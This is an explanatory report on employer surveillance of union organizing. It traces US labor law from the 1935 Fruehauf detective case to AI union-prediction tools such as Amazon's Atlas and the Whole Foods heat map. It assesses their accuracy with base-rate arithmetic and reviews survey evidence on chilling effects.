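# Employer Monitoring of Union Organizing: AI Prediction Systems and Their Legal Limits

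## Why does labor law protect organizing from employer spying?

Employer monitoring of union organizing means gathering information about whether workers are trying to act together, who leads them and how far they have got. The oldest method is a paid informant at the union meeting. A recent one is the union-prediction system, a model or index that uses data such as staff turnover and complaint records to estimate how likely a workplace or a particular person is to organize. American law on employer monitoring took shape in the 1930s, when informants were factory workers, and agencies and courts still rely largely on rules written for human informants when they deal with prediction software.

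One of the informants was a detective named Martin, whose case is described in *Fruehauf Trailer Co* (1935), a decision of the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that administers the main US labor statute. The Fruehauf Trailer Company in Detroit, then the largest business of its kind in the United States, hired him through a detective agency early in 1934. Its vice-president, Earl Vosler, admitted that Martin's duty was "to ferret out the union activities of the men". The company gave him a job in the plant so that he could qualify for membership of the local autoworkers' union, which had 177 active members in a production workforce of about 400. He joined and eventually became treasurer, a position that gave him the membership list.

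Martin reported to the company more than once a week. The plant superintendent, Halpin, walked the factory floor with the lists in his hand and warned individual workers off the union. Fruehauf fired the union's president and vice-president on July 2, 1935, and six more men between July 5 and July 15. Some foremen gave no pretext. One asked Nicholas Trusch, a carpenter with five and a half years of good service, "Do you want your job or your union?" Martin was still attending union meetings, and when the members debated a strike on July 8, he spoke against it. Of the 67 who voted, 35 wanted to strike, ten short of the two-thirds that the union's rules required, and the Board found that Martin's influence had affected the result. The ninth man, a sub-foreman named J. L. Peterson, lost his job in October, after Martin ran into him leaving the Board's Detroit office and the detective agency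 told Vosler.

The Board ruled against Fruehauf that December. It held that firing men for joining the union was discrimination, and that employing Martin "for the purpose of espionage within the Union" interfered with the workers' right to organize. The order addressed the spying separately, which suggests that it would have been illegal even if nobody had lost a job. Fruehauf had to stop both practices, rehire seven of the men with back pay and post notices in the plant. The president and vice-president got nothing, because the Act had taken effect three days after their dismissal.

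An appeals court refused to enforce the order, but the Supreme Court sided with the Board in *National Labor Relations Board v. Fruehauf Trailer Co* (1937). The opinion contains very little reasoning about employer spying. Fruehauf had based its defense on the argument that the statute was unconstitutional and did not reach its business, and its lawyers conceded that they had called no witnesses on the unfair practices. Chief Justice Hughes upheld the statute on the reasoning of *Jones & Laughlin*, a steel company's case decided the same day, and dealt with the spying and the firings together in one sentence about the sufficiency of the evidence. The rule that an employer may not plant a spy therefore came from the Board, and the Court let it stand without discussing it.

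### The spying trade

Martin was not unusual. *The Spectator* (1937), a British weekly, counted more than two hundred American detective agencies that sold an "industrial service" to employers. The typical operative took a job in the plant, befriended the other workers and wrote a daily report. If there was a union, he joined it and tried to win office, preferably as secretary, because the secretary kept the names.

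Most of what is known about labor spying comes from a Senate subcommittee that Robert La Follette Jr. of Wisconsin chaired from 1936 until it ended in 1941. According to John E. Miller's *La Follette Civil Liberties Committee*, its first phase dealt with strikebreakers, private police, stocks of tear gas and guns, and labor spies, the main weapons employers used against unions. The committee counted 3,871 spies between 1933 and 1937. Its report on espionage listed some 2,500 companies as clients of detective agencies and called spying a "common, almost universal practice in American industry", according to *Time*'s *Espionage Exposed*. The spies included 304 operatives of Pinkerton, the best known of the agencies, in 93 national and international unions. About a third of these operatives held union office, and one had become vice-president of a national union.

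General Motors officials testified that the company had paid agencies $994,855.68 between January 1934 and July 1936, which is strong evidence of its spending. The committee's estimate that US employers together spent at least $80 million a year is less certain. Its scale is plausible, since it averages $32,000 for each of 2,500 clients, compared with roughly $385,000 a year at General Motors. But the committee had compiled its client list largely from questionnaires to the agencies, and *Time* noted that some of the listed firms had hired detectives to catch petty thieves. The $80 million may also include such work and so be too high.

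The favorite example at the time of the damage spies could do was Flint, Michigan, where a federal autoworkers' union at General Motors had spies on its executive board. *The Spectator* put the union's membership at 26,000 in 1935 and 122 a year later, and blamed the spies; *Time* gave 20,000 and 120, over two years. Neither compared Flint with a similar plant that had no spies, so their figures don't show how much of the collapse the spies caused. There is more direct evidence that workers were afraid. Organizers who arrived in Flint afterwards had to advertise a meeting for Polish workers as a lecture on Poland. The spies were often people whom their workmates had trusted for years. A second article in *The Spectator* (1937) reported that Roy Williams, who was both recording secretary of the union at the Graham-Paige car company and an agency's operative, had been there for 17 years, and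 that a union leader told the committee he was "the best liked and most popular man" in the company.

Employers also bought information about plants where they had no workers. An official in charge of purchasing at Chrysler testified that he ordered spy reports on suppliers' plants without telling the suppliers' managers, sometimes before buying anything from those suppliers. Chrysler said it wanted to secure a steady flow of materials. In modern terms, it was using informants' reports to assess the risk of labor trouble at each site.

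The committee published seventy-five volumes of transcripts and documents, and Miller credits it with making employers less inclined to use strong-arm methods. It led to no new legislation, however, because Congress never enacted the bill La Follette introduced against the practices he had documented. Any protection federal labor law gives workers against spying therefore comes from a statute Congress passed before the hearings began.

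### What Congress wrote in 1935

In the opening findings of the National Labor Relations Act (NLRA) of July 1935, Congress explained why it protected organizing. It found that individual workers have less bargaining power than organized employers, which depresses wages, and that some employers' refusal to let workers organize leads to strikes that disrupt commerce. Privacy was not among its reasons. This helps explain why a worker who complains about surveillance under the NLRA must show that it was connected to organizing, not just that the employer was watching.

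The central right is in Section 7 of the *National Labor Relations Act*, as published by the NLRB. Employees may organize, form, join or assist unions, bargain through representatives they have chosen, and engage in "other concerted activities" for their mutual aid or protection. Since 1947 they have also had the right to refrain. Concerted activity means workers acting together, or on each other's behalf, over pay or conditions, with or without a union. Two cashiers who discuss a safety problem are covered, and so is one cashier who raises it for the rest or tries to get the others to act, according to the NLRB's *Employee Rights*. This matters a lot for monitoring because the protection begins long before anyone has signed a union card.

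Section 8 prohibits what the Act calls unfair labor practices. An employer violates Section 8(a)(1) if it does anything to "interfere with, restrain, or coerce" workers who use their Section 7 rights. Under Section 8(a)(3), it may not discriminate in hiring, firing or working conditions to encourage or discourage union membership. Under Section 8(a)(5), it may not refuse to bargain with the union its employees have chosen. This duty to bargain can cover monitoring technology, but it helps only workers who already have a union. In *Fruehauf*, the Board found that the use of the detective violated Section 8(a)(1) and that the firings violated both Section 8(a)(1) and Section 8(a)(3).

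The words "surveillance" and "privacy" do not appear in the National Labor Relations Act. "Surveillance" entered labor law through the Board's orders. In March 1936, the Board ordered a clothing manufacturer to stop "maintaining surveillance" of a union's activities, an order the Supreme Court reviewed in *National Labor Relations Bd. v. Friedman-Harry Marks Clothing Co*. The rules developed since then on when an employer may watch, and with what tools, are all case law built on the Act's phrase "interfere with, restrain, or coerce", so the Board can revise them without a vote in Congress.

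### Who enforces the Act, and for whom

In *Fruehauf* the Board both issued the complaint and decided the case, but Congress separated those roles in 1947. Now anyone, including a worker or union, can file a charge with one of the agency's regional offices, which investigate under the authority of the General Counsel. If the charge appears to have merit, the General Counsel issues a complaint and prosecutes it before an administrative law judge, and the five-member Board decides the case, according to the NLRB's *Who We Are*. The Board can't enforce its own orders and needs a federal appeals court to do so, as Fruehauf's resistance showed.

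The General Counsel has "final authority" over whether to issue a complaint, so the Board considers a new legal theory about software only if the General Counsel chooses to argue it. A complaint also cannot rest on conduct that occurred more than six months before the charge was filed, which makes secret monitoring harder to challenge. The men Fruehauf fired knew within hours that they had lost their jobs, and mostly why, but a worker who learns after a year that a program had flagged her store may be too late to file a charge.

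The President appoints the General Counsel for four years and the Board's members for five, with the Senate's consent. The Act lets the President remove a Board member only for neglect of duty or malfeasance, but that protection now seems unlikely to survive. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court struck down the parallel protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission. The law firm Proskauer concluded in *What the Supreme Court's Slaughter Decision Means for the NLRB* that the Court's reasoning strongly suggests the same result for the labor board. The Board's doctrine has often shifted before, but it may now shift faster. After the Senate confirmed two more members in August 2026, Law360's *Confirmations To Labor Board Set Up Policy Shift* reported that the Board was ready to rethink many union-friendly precedents from the Biden years. The current General Counsel, Crystal Carey, has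 circulated a list of precedents to change.

The NLRA does not cover independent contractors, supervisors, farm laborers, domestic workers in private homes, people who work for a parent or spouse, government employees, or railroad and airline staff, who are covered by a separate statute. The contractor exclusion probably affects the most workers today. If a delivery company's drivers really are independent contractors, the Act does not stop the company from predicting which of them will organize, or from dropping those it identifies. States can protect some excluded workers. Harvard's Center for Labor and a Just Economy points to New York, where a state statute gives bargaining rights to private-sector workers the federal Act excludes.

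Congress excluded supervisors and contractors from the Act's protection in 1947, so Peterson, the Fruehauf sub-foreman whom the Board ordered reinstated in 1935, might well have no case today. He interviewed job applicants, and a supervisor is now anyone who uses independent judgment to hire other employees or effectively to recommend hiring them. The Act may still protect a supervisor whom the employer punishes for refusing to break it, which could include a manager who declines to inform on the staff.

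### Watching, inferring and acting

The law treats watching workers organize differently from acting on the information, but Martin's work makes the two easy to confuse. He watched the organizing by sitting in the union's meetings and copying its membership list. Halpin then used that information to threaten the men on the list, and the company fired them. Between watching and acting, an employer without a spy can try to infer organizing, or its likelihood, from facts about something else. Fruehauf hardly needed this step because its spy had the actual names.

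The best-known example is a heat map used by Whole Foods, Amazon's grocery chain, which Business Insider reported on in 2020. Mignucci's *Extraordinary Times, Extraordinary Measures* describes how the company ranked its stores by their "risk" of unionization on more than two dozen measures, including turnover, racial diversity, calls to a human resources tipline, and distance from a union office. Producing these scores did not require anyone to attend a union meeting, and many of the stores may not have held any.

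Employers tried to predict who would support a union before they had computers, though. Fruehauf told Peterson to find out whether job applicants belonged to a union or "believed in unionism", and said that such people were objectionable. Asking about belief, and not only membership, was a way to predict what applicants would do once they worked in the plant. An individual-level score is meant to make the same prediction without an interview.

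The law treats watching workers differently from acting on what the employer learns. Watching falls under Section 8(a)(1), and Mignucci's example of a clear violation is a supervisor who puts cameras in the break room after hearing rumors of a union drive. Acting falls under Section 8(a)(3) as well when the employer fires, demotes or refuses to hire someone because of union activity. An employer that learns of discontent might instead raise pay, send managers to argue against the union, or change shift schedules. Section 8(c) protects the arguing so long as it contains no threat or promise. The law on schedule changes is less clear. Mignucci describes an automated scheduler that shuffles everyone's shifts and happens to separate an organizer from her allies, and she thinks that an employer who does this has not clearly broken the Act.

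Section 8 does not obviously prohibit an employer from inferring that workers may organize. It bars employers from acts that "interfere with, restrain, or coerce" workers, and a score in a head-office database may not affect anyone until a manager uses it. The Board in *Fruehauf* did condemn the hiring of the detective as well as the firings that followed, which suggests that gathering information can be unlawful in itself. But that case involved espionage inside a union, and the Board found that Halpin's tours of the factory with the list spread "suspicion, unrest, and confusion" among the men. Workers at a store with a high score would ordinarily not see a list or anyone carrying one.

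## What do union-prediction systems measure, and how accurate are they?

Outsiders rarely see union-prediction scores, and most of what the public knows about these systems comes from leaks and lawsuits. The fullest account is of Atlas, which Amazon uses to estimate where its warehouse workers are likely to organize. Details of Atlas came out in 2026 through a dispute between Amazon and Unifor, a Canadian union, at British Columbia's labor board. *Documents reveal how Amazon managers are trained to spot union activity* (Sagan, 2026) reported on the files in June, and other journalists published more of their contents that autumn.

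The files appear to be training material for managers in Canada, with an appendix on Atlas and lists of warehouses. They date from 2024, so Amazon may have changed the tool since. Fong (2026), in *How Amazon Busts Unions, In Its Own Words*, and Rosenblum (2026), in *Amazon Is Deploying AI to Spy on Its Workers and Bust Unions*, give the two longest accounts. They are colleagues at the same research center, got the documents from the union, and openly dislike the company. Still, there is little reason to doubt that the documents are authentic. When Unifor tried to use them before the board, Amazon objected that they were legally irrelevant, and it has disputed what Atlas is for in its replies to reporters without denying that the tool exists.

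### What goes into Atlas

Amazon's documents describe Atlas as a "labour risk framework" that uses "hundreds of data points". Many are ordinary records about a building and its staff. Rosenblum lists completed trainings, injuries (from first aid to serious cases), workers' ratings of their managers, length of service and turnover. Others describe the surroundings, such as the local minimum wage and economic conditions, and how close the warehouse is to another workplace where a union is active. Atlas also includes the temperature inside and outside the building.

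Amazon might include most of these because they can encourage organizing. Injuries and heat give workers grievances, and a nearby campaign gives them an example. Turnover is harder to interpret. A warehouse with high turnover probably has unhappy workers, but it also loses the ones who have signed union cards, so an organizer there has to start over every few months. The model's designers would have to learn from past campaigns, or assume, whether high turnover should raise or lower a site's risk.

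Atlas also takes in what workers write. Fong explains that anyone at a computer or workstation gets a daily question about the workplace through a program called Connections, and that machine-learning models analyze the answers and summarize them for managers. Workers can also post complaints to senior leaders on an internal message board, Voice of the Associate. Amazon feeds the answers and the complaints into Atlas, along with posts from outside forums such as Reddit. The software picks out phrases and "common keywords" and counts upvotes and other reactions to comments, so a complaint with many upvotes presumably weighs more than the same complaint with none.

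The American Prospect (2025) describes a study by a researcher named Wiggin, which found that Amazon had earlier monitored more than 43 Facebook groups, most of them nominally private, as well as websites and subreddits. That program was meant to "capture" workers' posts and categorize them for possible investigation. Atlas seems to use similar material for a different purpose, turning posts into a measure of the mood at a site.

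The last input to a warehouse's score is organizing itself. When managers detect it, Amazon records an "employee relations event" and gives the event a severity score. High-severity events include signing union cards, taking demands to a manager as a group, protests, sickouts and work stoppages. *Amazon uses AI to monitor union risk in UK warehouses* (Breese, 2026) adds that previous industrial action at a site also counts toward its rating. The score therefore depends partly on organizing that has already happened. That is sensible if the aim is to know where trouble is, but it makes the score harder to judge as a prediction, because a site where workers struck last year is easy to identify as high-risk.

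### From score to response

Atlas combines all this into a number between 100 and 900, which Amazon calls a Labor Continuity Score. Low scores mean high risk, and Amazon tells leaders in the documents that higher scores are "better". Fong calls the method a mathematical forecasting model, which could mean anything from a weighted checklist to a neural network.

Amazon then sorts warehouses into five tiers. Tier 5 means "no immediate perceived risk", and Tier 3 covers sites where the company thinks labor activity is possible. Tier 2 sites score between 200 and 300, and Amazon expects them to move into Tier 1 eventually. Fong reports that the model moves sites only among Tiers 2 to 5 and that Tier 1 is for warehouses with active card signing or campaigns, although the documents' label for Tier 1, "future activity is imminent", sounds like a forecast. Press (2026) reads the documents the same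 way as Fong in *Amazon's Organizing Map*.

The sites in Tier 1 support that reading. There were 16, with 14 in the United States and Canada and two in Britain, according to Novara Media's *Amazon 'Uses AI in Warehouses to Predict Whether Workers Will Join Unions'* (2026). One of the British sites, near Coventry, was the first in the country where Amazon workers went on strike, in January 2023, and its entry mentions an "active organising campaign". Tier 1 also included Delta, the British Columbia warehouse in the dispute that brought the documents to light, where Unifor had been organizing since June 2023. Organizing was already under way at both sites, so identifying it did not require a model. If Atlas makes any useful predictions, they are in Tier 2.

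The documents are also most specific about workers' complaints in Tier 2. Workers at a warehouse in Riverside, California, complained about the required speed of stowing and picking. The complaints in Chicago were about favoritism by managers, in Portland about the women's restrooms, and in Woodland Park, New Jersey, about the music playlists and the noise. Press also found that comments on the internal message board were mostly negative in every region Amazon tracked over three months. If workers complain everywhere, complaints alone don't distinguish one site from another, so any useful signal would have to come from what workers complain about, how many agree, and whether the volume is rising.

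Amazon tracks how a site's risk changes over time. Its spreadsheet entry for LDJ5, a sorting center on Staten Island, marked the site "Risk Increase" in a red box, based on month-over-month figures. The entry listed bathroom breaks, equipment, rest breaks, management and temperature as the leading issues, and noted that "internal activists" were organizing.

Less is publicly known about what Amazon does with a bad rating. In the documents' vague wording, the tiers can "inform staffing decisions, resource planning, standard actions, and ownership" of labor risks. For four of the 16 Tier 1 sites, the spreadsheet included a note that the threat was high enough to justify sending the "rapid response" team, staff who travel to warehouses where organizing is under way. The other 12 had the same rating without that note, so a Tier 1 rating evidently did not trigger a visit automatically. Fong observes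 that the documents don't show how Amazon deploys its employee relations staff in response to the risks it identifies. The labor board's ruling on Delta describes a rapid response team arriving in February 2024, but the board inferred the reasons for the visit from evidence about the union campaign, and the visit doesn't prove that a score prompted it.

### Is Atlas a site-level tool?

An Amazon spokesperson told Breese that Atlas covers "site/building level activity only". The spokesperson said Amazon does not track "personal data", what individual workers think, whom they associate with or whether they have joined a union. Amazon says Atlas is meant to show where workers need more support and to make sure the company deals with the issues they raise.

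The published descriptions fit the first part of that answer. Atlas scores buildings, and none of the reports describes a score for a named worker. This matters legally as well as to workers, because it is much easier to show that an employer punished someone if the employer had that person's name on a list.

The claim about personal data is weaker, at least in the ordinary sense of the term. A worker's answer to a daily question is information about that worker, even if Amazon only uses the average. According to the documents, managers can also use the keyword analysis to do a "deep dive into the worker population driving the discussion". That population might be a whole shift, but if it is six people on the loading dock, a site-level tool comes close to identifying individuals.

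Sagan reports that the training materials ask staff to find "informal leaders" who have influence over their co-workers, and to talk to them often in the hope that they will volunteer useful information. If a score identifies the building and managers then identify the people, an employer could get much of what it would get from an individual-level score. The documents don't establish that Amazon uses the two together in this way, but Atlas being site-level would not prevent it.

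Amazon's account of Atlas's purpose is also incomplete. The lists of complaints would help a company that wanted to fix restrooms and noisy playlists, but a system built only for that would rank warehouses by how bad the problems were. Atlas ranks them by how likely workers are to organize over the problems, so a building full of miserable workers who would never act together should get a good score. The documents also refer to "labour union targets" and "internal or external labour threats".

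### Heat maps, surveys and dossiers

The Whole Foods heat map is an older site-level system. Computer Weekly's *Amazon's Whole Foods uses heat mapping to track unionisation efforts* reports that it covered all 510 of the chain's stores, citing Business Insider, which had seen documents and spoken to at least five people who knew about the tool. The heat map used far fewer measures than Atlas, and The Verge's *Whole Foods is Reportedly Using a Heat Map to Track Stores* (2020) explains that it grouped them under "external risks", "store risks" and "team member sentiment". The external risks included the distance to a union, the size of the local union membership and the number of charges filed with the NLRB.

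The external measures are probably included because a union drive depends on a union as well as on the workers. Workers at an unhappy store with no organizer within a hundred miles may never be asked to sign a union card. Amazon appears to have had the same idea when it planned another tool for tracking unions, which a leaked memo revealed. In an account of the memo hosted by Rutgers, a former human resources manager suggested the tool could factor in the financial strength of nearby unions and how often their campaigns had produced contracts. The manager also pointed out that it could reroute customer orders around severe storms so that workers could stay home. Software that maps risks to warehouses can have several uses, and outsiders who know only that it exists can't tell which is the main one.

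Racial diversity was the most troubling measure in the Whole Foods map. OnLabor, a labor law blog, noted that the model rated more diverse stores as lower risk. That pattern might be real, or it might reflect something else, such as the neighborhoods where diverse stores are located. An employer could improve a store's score by reducing turnover or safety violations, and fewer violations would also make the store safer. But changing the racial mix of the staff to improve the score would be using race to prevent organizing.

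Some vendors sell predictions about units smaller than a store. *Who's Got the Power?*, a 2026 white paper by Frerick, Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji for two American advocacy groups, describes products from Perceptyx, a company that runs employee surveys. The tools combine survey answers with data on sales, finances, productivity and ethnicity to predict which locations, teams and individuals are more likely to organize. Vendors now usually market such products as "employee listening" or "people analytics". A worker answering a survey about her manager would have no reason to think her answers could be used to predict union organizing.

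One reason for employers to buy software like this is that consultants who specialize in defeating unions are expensive. An Iowa hospital spent between $20,600 and $34,000 a day on them, and Frerick and colleagues argue that such prices push employers to reuse data they already hold. Littler Mendelson, a law firm that represents employers, has used heat maps of "union vulnerability" and sells its clients a platform for analyzing their own data.

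In January 2021, Vice exposed files that IRI Consultants had compiled on hospital employees. They are the nearest modern equivalent to the list that the detective Martin copied for Fruehauf. The firm, now apparently called People Results, recorded workers' personality, temperament, motivations, ethnicity, family background, finances, health, work ethic and disciplinary history, as well as their spouses' jobs. It scored workers on how likely they were to organize or to vote for a union. The files included descriptions such as "lazy", "money-oriented" and "single mother". In 2023, a leak showed that a consultant for St. Peter's Health, a hospital in Montana, had collected nurses' disciplinary records and details about their money and families.

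IRI's scores seem to reflect people's opinions, while Atlas is a forecasting model. The model isn't obviously the more dangerous of the two. A consultant can learn from a dossier that a worker is short of money, and so how to approach her, whereas a manager can learn from a site score only where to look. But an employer with enough data can move from information about sites to information about individuals. Frerick and colleagues list Walmart, Delta, Starbucks and several other large companies as using an AI tool that gauges sentiment in employees' messages, with a companion tool that can identify people whom the first keeps anonymous. They present no evidence that these companies have used these tools to find organizers. They also concede that there is no definitive link between union-avoidance consultants and data brokers, although registries in California and Texas show that many brokers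 sell information about union activity.

### Older predictions

Employers were buying predictions about unions long before this software existed. Nathan Shefferman, who had handled labor relations for the retailer Sears, Roebuck, set up a consulting firm in Chicago in 1939 with Sears's backing. Its services included personality tests meant to help employers avoid hiring people who would favor a union. The tests served the same purpose as the question Fruehauf told Peterson to ask, whether an applicant "believed in unionism", but applicants might not notice what the tests were for. A Senate committee under John McClellan investigated Shefferman in 1957. More recently, according to Frerick and colleagues, HireRight developed a similar product that uses social media to predict whether a job applicant would become a whistleblower.

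Sears itself took a different approach, which modern site-level tools resemble more. It began surveying its employees' attitudes at the end of the 1930s. Sanford Jacoby's *Employee Attitude Testing at Sears, Roebuck and Company, 1938–1960* (1986) showed that one purpose was to avoid unions. An organizer might get a hearing at a store with low morale, and head office could send someone to deal with the grievances first. Much later, former Walmart managers and critics of the company described a "Union Probability Index" that rated stores on similar grounds. Walmart kept the initials but changed the name to "unaddressed people issues". The same score could be presented as a measure of union risk or of workplace problems, the same ambiguity as in Amazon's defense of Atlas.

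Compared with these, Atlas is new mainly in how much data it collects and how often. A survey records how a store's workers felt on one occasion, and those who answer know they are being surveyed. Atlas draws on daily questions, message boards and Reddit, so the employer can track changes from month to month, and some of the people supplying the data don't know they are doing so.

### What is known about accuracy

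Amazon, Whole Foods, Perceptyx and IRI are not known to have published error rates for their predictions, so nobody outside these companies can say whether the tools work. Neither the use of hundreds of data points nor a vendor's confidence in its product shows that the predictions are accurate.

One case suggests that Atlas may work. The Riverside warehouse, DJT6, had the lowest score of any Tier 2 site in the documents, 223, and the press reports that it has since had three walkouts, the latest in September 2026. A working model would predict this, but one correct prediction is weak evidence without a count of the wrong ones. To test Atlas, a researcher would need the scores of all the warehouses on one date, a definition of organizing, and a list of what happened at each site in, say, the following year. The most damaging evidence against the model would be organizing at a warehouse that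 Amazon had rated Tier 4, but the charts that journalists have described cover only Tiers 1 and 2.

The test would also need to compare Atlas with a simple baseline, such as a rule that flags places where workers have organized before. Bessemer, Alabama, was in Tier 2, with complaints about shifts and attendance, but it had already held the first NLRB election at an Amazon warehouse in the United States, and then a rerun. News coverage alone would have been enough to put it on the list. If Atlas is no more accurate than the baseline, its other inputs make it more intrusive without improving its predictions.

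Amazon's predictions are also hard to check because the company acts on them. If a Tier 2 site gets new managers, repaired restrooms and a series of friendly conversations about unions, and no campaign follows, either the model was wrong about the site or the response worked. A company could distinguish between the two only by leaving some high-risk sites alone, which it has little reason to do.

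The published tests date from the 1970s. The closest to a site-level system is W. Clay Hamner and Frank Smith's *Work Attitudes as Predictors of Unionization Activity* (1978), which used attitude surveys of about 88,000 clerical, sales and technical employees in 250 units at Sears. Some organizing followed the survey in half of the units but not in the other half. Attitudes in the surveys accounted for about 30 percent of the variation in how far organizing later went. That is a strong result for a questionnaire, though it leaves most of the variation unexplained. It supports the idea behind employee-listening products, that discontent shows up before a union does.

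The best-known study of individuals is *Union Representation Elections: Law and Reality* (1976), by Julius Getman, Stephen Goldberg and Jeanne Herman. They interviewed more than a thousand workers in 31 elections, before the campaign got going and again after the vote. The researchers correctly predicted 81 percent of the workers' votes from what the workers said in the first interview about their jobs, unions and how they meant to vote. They concluded that campaigns changed few minds, but William Dickens, an economist who reanalyzed the data in 1983, thought employers' campaigns mattered enough to change the results of some elections.

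The 81 percent figure probably overstates how accurate an employer's software would be. Getman and his colleagues asked workers directly how they intended to vote, as outsiders with no power to fire them, and only in workplaces where an election was already coming. An employer that questions its workers about their votes risks breaking the law, and Amazon's own training tells managers not to interrogate anyone, so software has to guess from indirect signs. Modern software may make up some of the difference with far more data than any interviewer had, but it would be surprising if it could do much better than workers' own statements.

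### Rare events

Both studies' results look better than a real tool's would because organizing was far more common in their samples than it is at most companies in most years. Half of Hamner and Smith's units had seen organizing, and all the workers Getman's team interviewed had a union election coming up.

Suppose a company has 1,000 sites, 20 of which will see a union drive in the next year. Its prediction tool flags 50 sites, including 12 of those 20.

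| | Drive | No drive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 12 | 38 | 50 |
| Not flagged | 8 | 942 | 950 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Suppose a tool screens 1,000 sites, 20 of which have union drives. It flags 50 sites, but only 12 of those flags (24 percent) are right, and it misses the other eight drives. A vendor could still truthfully call the tool 95 percent accurate, because it classifies 954 sites correctly (the 12 drives it caught and the 942 sites it correctly left unflagged). A tool that never flagged anything would be 98 percent accurate but useless. Judging a union-prediction system therefore also requires knowing what share of its flags were right and what share of the drives it caught.

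The first of those figures depends heavily on how common drives are. If s is the share of drives the tool catches, f the share of quiet sites it flags by mistake, and p the share of all sites that will see a drive, then

share of flags that are right = (s × p) / (s × p + f × (1 − p)).

In the example, s is 60 percent, f is about 3.9 percent (38 of 980) and p is 2 percent, so 24 percent of the flags are right. If the same tool were used at a company where one site in ten will see a drive, about 63 percent of its flags would be right. At a company where only one site in 200 will, about 7 percent would be. A vendor that tested its product in an industry with many union campaigns could therefore give accurate figures that would badly mislead a buyer in an industry with few.

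The same arithmetic shows why the 81 percent from the election study can't simply carry over to predicting drives. A tool that correctly classified 81 percent of the sites that will see a drive and 81 percent of those that won't would catch about 16 of the 20 drives among the 1,000 sites. It would also flag about 186 sites that won't have one, so only about 8 percent of its flags would be right.

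Even a tool as poor as the invented one could be useful to an employer. A site picked at random has a 2 percent chance of a drive, while a flagged one has a 24 percent chance, 12 times as high. If the response is inexpensive, such as a visit from a human resources manager, and other people bear most of the harm from errors, the employer may accept 38 wasted visits in exchange for 12 useful ones.

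When a program scores individuals instead of sites, workers bear the consequences of its errors. Suppose a program with the same error rates scored 1,000 employees instead of 1,000 sites, and 20 of them would help lead a union drive. It would flag 50 people, 38 of whom had no such plans, and miss 8 of the 20 organizers. If managers then watched those 50 more closely or passed them over for promotion, most of the people affected would have been flagged by mistake.

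## Does monitoring discourage workers from organizing?

Monitoring can discourage organizing even if every prediction based on it is wrong. A worker who believes that managers read the message board may decide not to sign a union card, whether or not anyone reads it. Labor lawyers call this a chilling effect, meaning that workers hold back from lawful activity because they fear the employer will notice or punish it. It is hard to measure because it consists of conversations workers don't have and petitions they don't file. Researchers have mostly measured related things, such as how often employers monitor union drives and who wins the vote.

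### Surveys of union organizers

The most widely repeated figures come from Kate Bronfenbrenner, a labor researcher at Cornell University. For *No Holds Barred*, Bronfenbrenner (2009) drew a random sample of 1,004 NLRB elections held from 1999 to 2003 in units of 50 or more eligible voters. The unions' lead organizers responded for 562 of these elections and reported some type of surveillance in 14 percent. She repeated the survey for elections between January 2016 and June 2021, and 286 organizers responded, 47 percent of those she had contact details for. They reported surveillance in 32 percent of elections, a preliminary result that Bronfenbrenner (2022) gave in *Testimony before the United States House Committee on Education and Labor*.

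The rise from 14 to 32 percent covers surveillance of every type, though Frerick and colleagues, among others, describe it as a doubling of electronic surveillance. In the later survey, organizers reported cameras in 18 percent of elections and monitoring of workers' social media in 13 percent. Bronfenbrenner's "electronic" category, which includes key cards, ID badges, phone apps and GPS, came to 11 percent, the same as her figure for electronic surveillance in the earlier survey. The two categories probably don't match, so the equal figures don't show that nothing changed, and employers can hardly have monitored much social media in 1999. But part of the rise may come from the questionnaire, since the later one had separate items for cameras, badges and so on, and people remember more when prompted with specific examples.

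Organizers have an interest in describing employers as ruthless. Bronfenbrenner answers that their reports have been consistent over the years and match the documents, and that employers would be unlikely to report their own illegal acts honestly. The labor board's records partly support the organizers' reports. Unions filed 90 allegations of surveillance related to the 1,004 elections she studied, and 48 percent of those allegations ended in a settlement or a decision at least partly in the union's favor. A more serious problem is that organizers can report only what they notice, and Bronfenbrenner thinks her figures greatly undercount surveillance for this reason. For example, an organizer at a warehouse that Atlas had scored would not have known to mention the score.

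She also surveyed only drives that reached an election, so her sample could not include stores where workers talked about a union once and then dropped the idea out of fear. The chilling effect would be strongest in these cases. Employers do start surveillance early, and unions filed 26 percent of the surveillance allegations before any election petition.

Subject to that limitation, the table compares win rates in elections where organizers reported surveillance and elections where they did not. It makes the same comparison for attempts to infiltrate the union's organizing committee.

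| | 1999–2003 | 2016–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Elections with any surveillance | 14% | 32% |
| Union win rate with surveillance | 58% | 59% |
| Union win rate without it | 48% | 73% |
| Elections with attempted infiltration | 28% | 16% |
| Union win rate with infiltration | 44% | 38% |
| Union win rate without it | 51% | 75% |

Unions won almost the same share of the elections where the employer watched them in both periods. Their win rate in other elections rose, so watched elections went from having the higher win rate in the earlier period to having one 14 points lower in the later period. Much of that rise had nothing to do with monitoring, so the reversal is weak evidence that surveillance had started to work. Unions had moved toward employers who resisted less, such as museums and other nonprofits. In 13 percent of the later elections the employer ran no campaign, and unions won 90 percent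 of those. Without those elections, the gap is 12 points, 56 percent against 68. With only about 90 watched elections in the sample, a gap of that size is on the edge of what chance could produce.

The gap for infiltration is 37 points, much larger than for surveillance as a whole. Infiltration means trying to get someone inside the organizing committee, as Fruehauf did with Martin, and it has become less common. A person in the room may do more damage to the union than a camera. It is also possible that only the most hostile employers try infiltration, and that they would have beaten the union anyway.

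### Bessemer and three other campaigns

Case studies can show how employers use monitoring during a union drive, which the surveys can't. Teke Wiggin's *Weaponizing the Workplace* (2025), the study that described Amazon's monitoring of Facebook groups, is mainly about the company's campaign against the union at its Bessemer warehouse. The American Prospect reports that Wiggin, of Northwestern University, drew on dozens of interviews with workers and on records he requested from the labor board.

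Much of what Wiggin found concerns equipment that Amazon already used to direct work. Amazon sent anti-union messages to workers' devices, and questions that workers believed were meant to find out whether they supported the union. At compulsory meetings about the union, staff scanned workers to check their efficiency and disciplinary records. In what Wiggin calls "algorithmic slack-cutting", Amazon also enforced its quotas less strictly during the campaign, stopped firing people automatically for missing them, and sent human resources managers onto the floor to hear complaints that workers had previously had to take to a largely automated system.

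The union lost the Bessemer election by 1,798 votes to 738, with 5,867 workers eligible. One lost election can't prove that the surveillance system was "highly effective", though The American Prospect wrote that it did. The board later ordered a second vote because of Amazon's conduct, and we can't know how Bessemer workers would have voted without monitoring. Amazon workers at JFK8, a Staten Island warehouse, won their election in April 2022. Amazon also cut workers slack on the rules when it most needed their goodwill, which suggests it thought strict monitoring was losing it votes.

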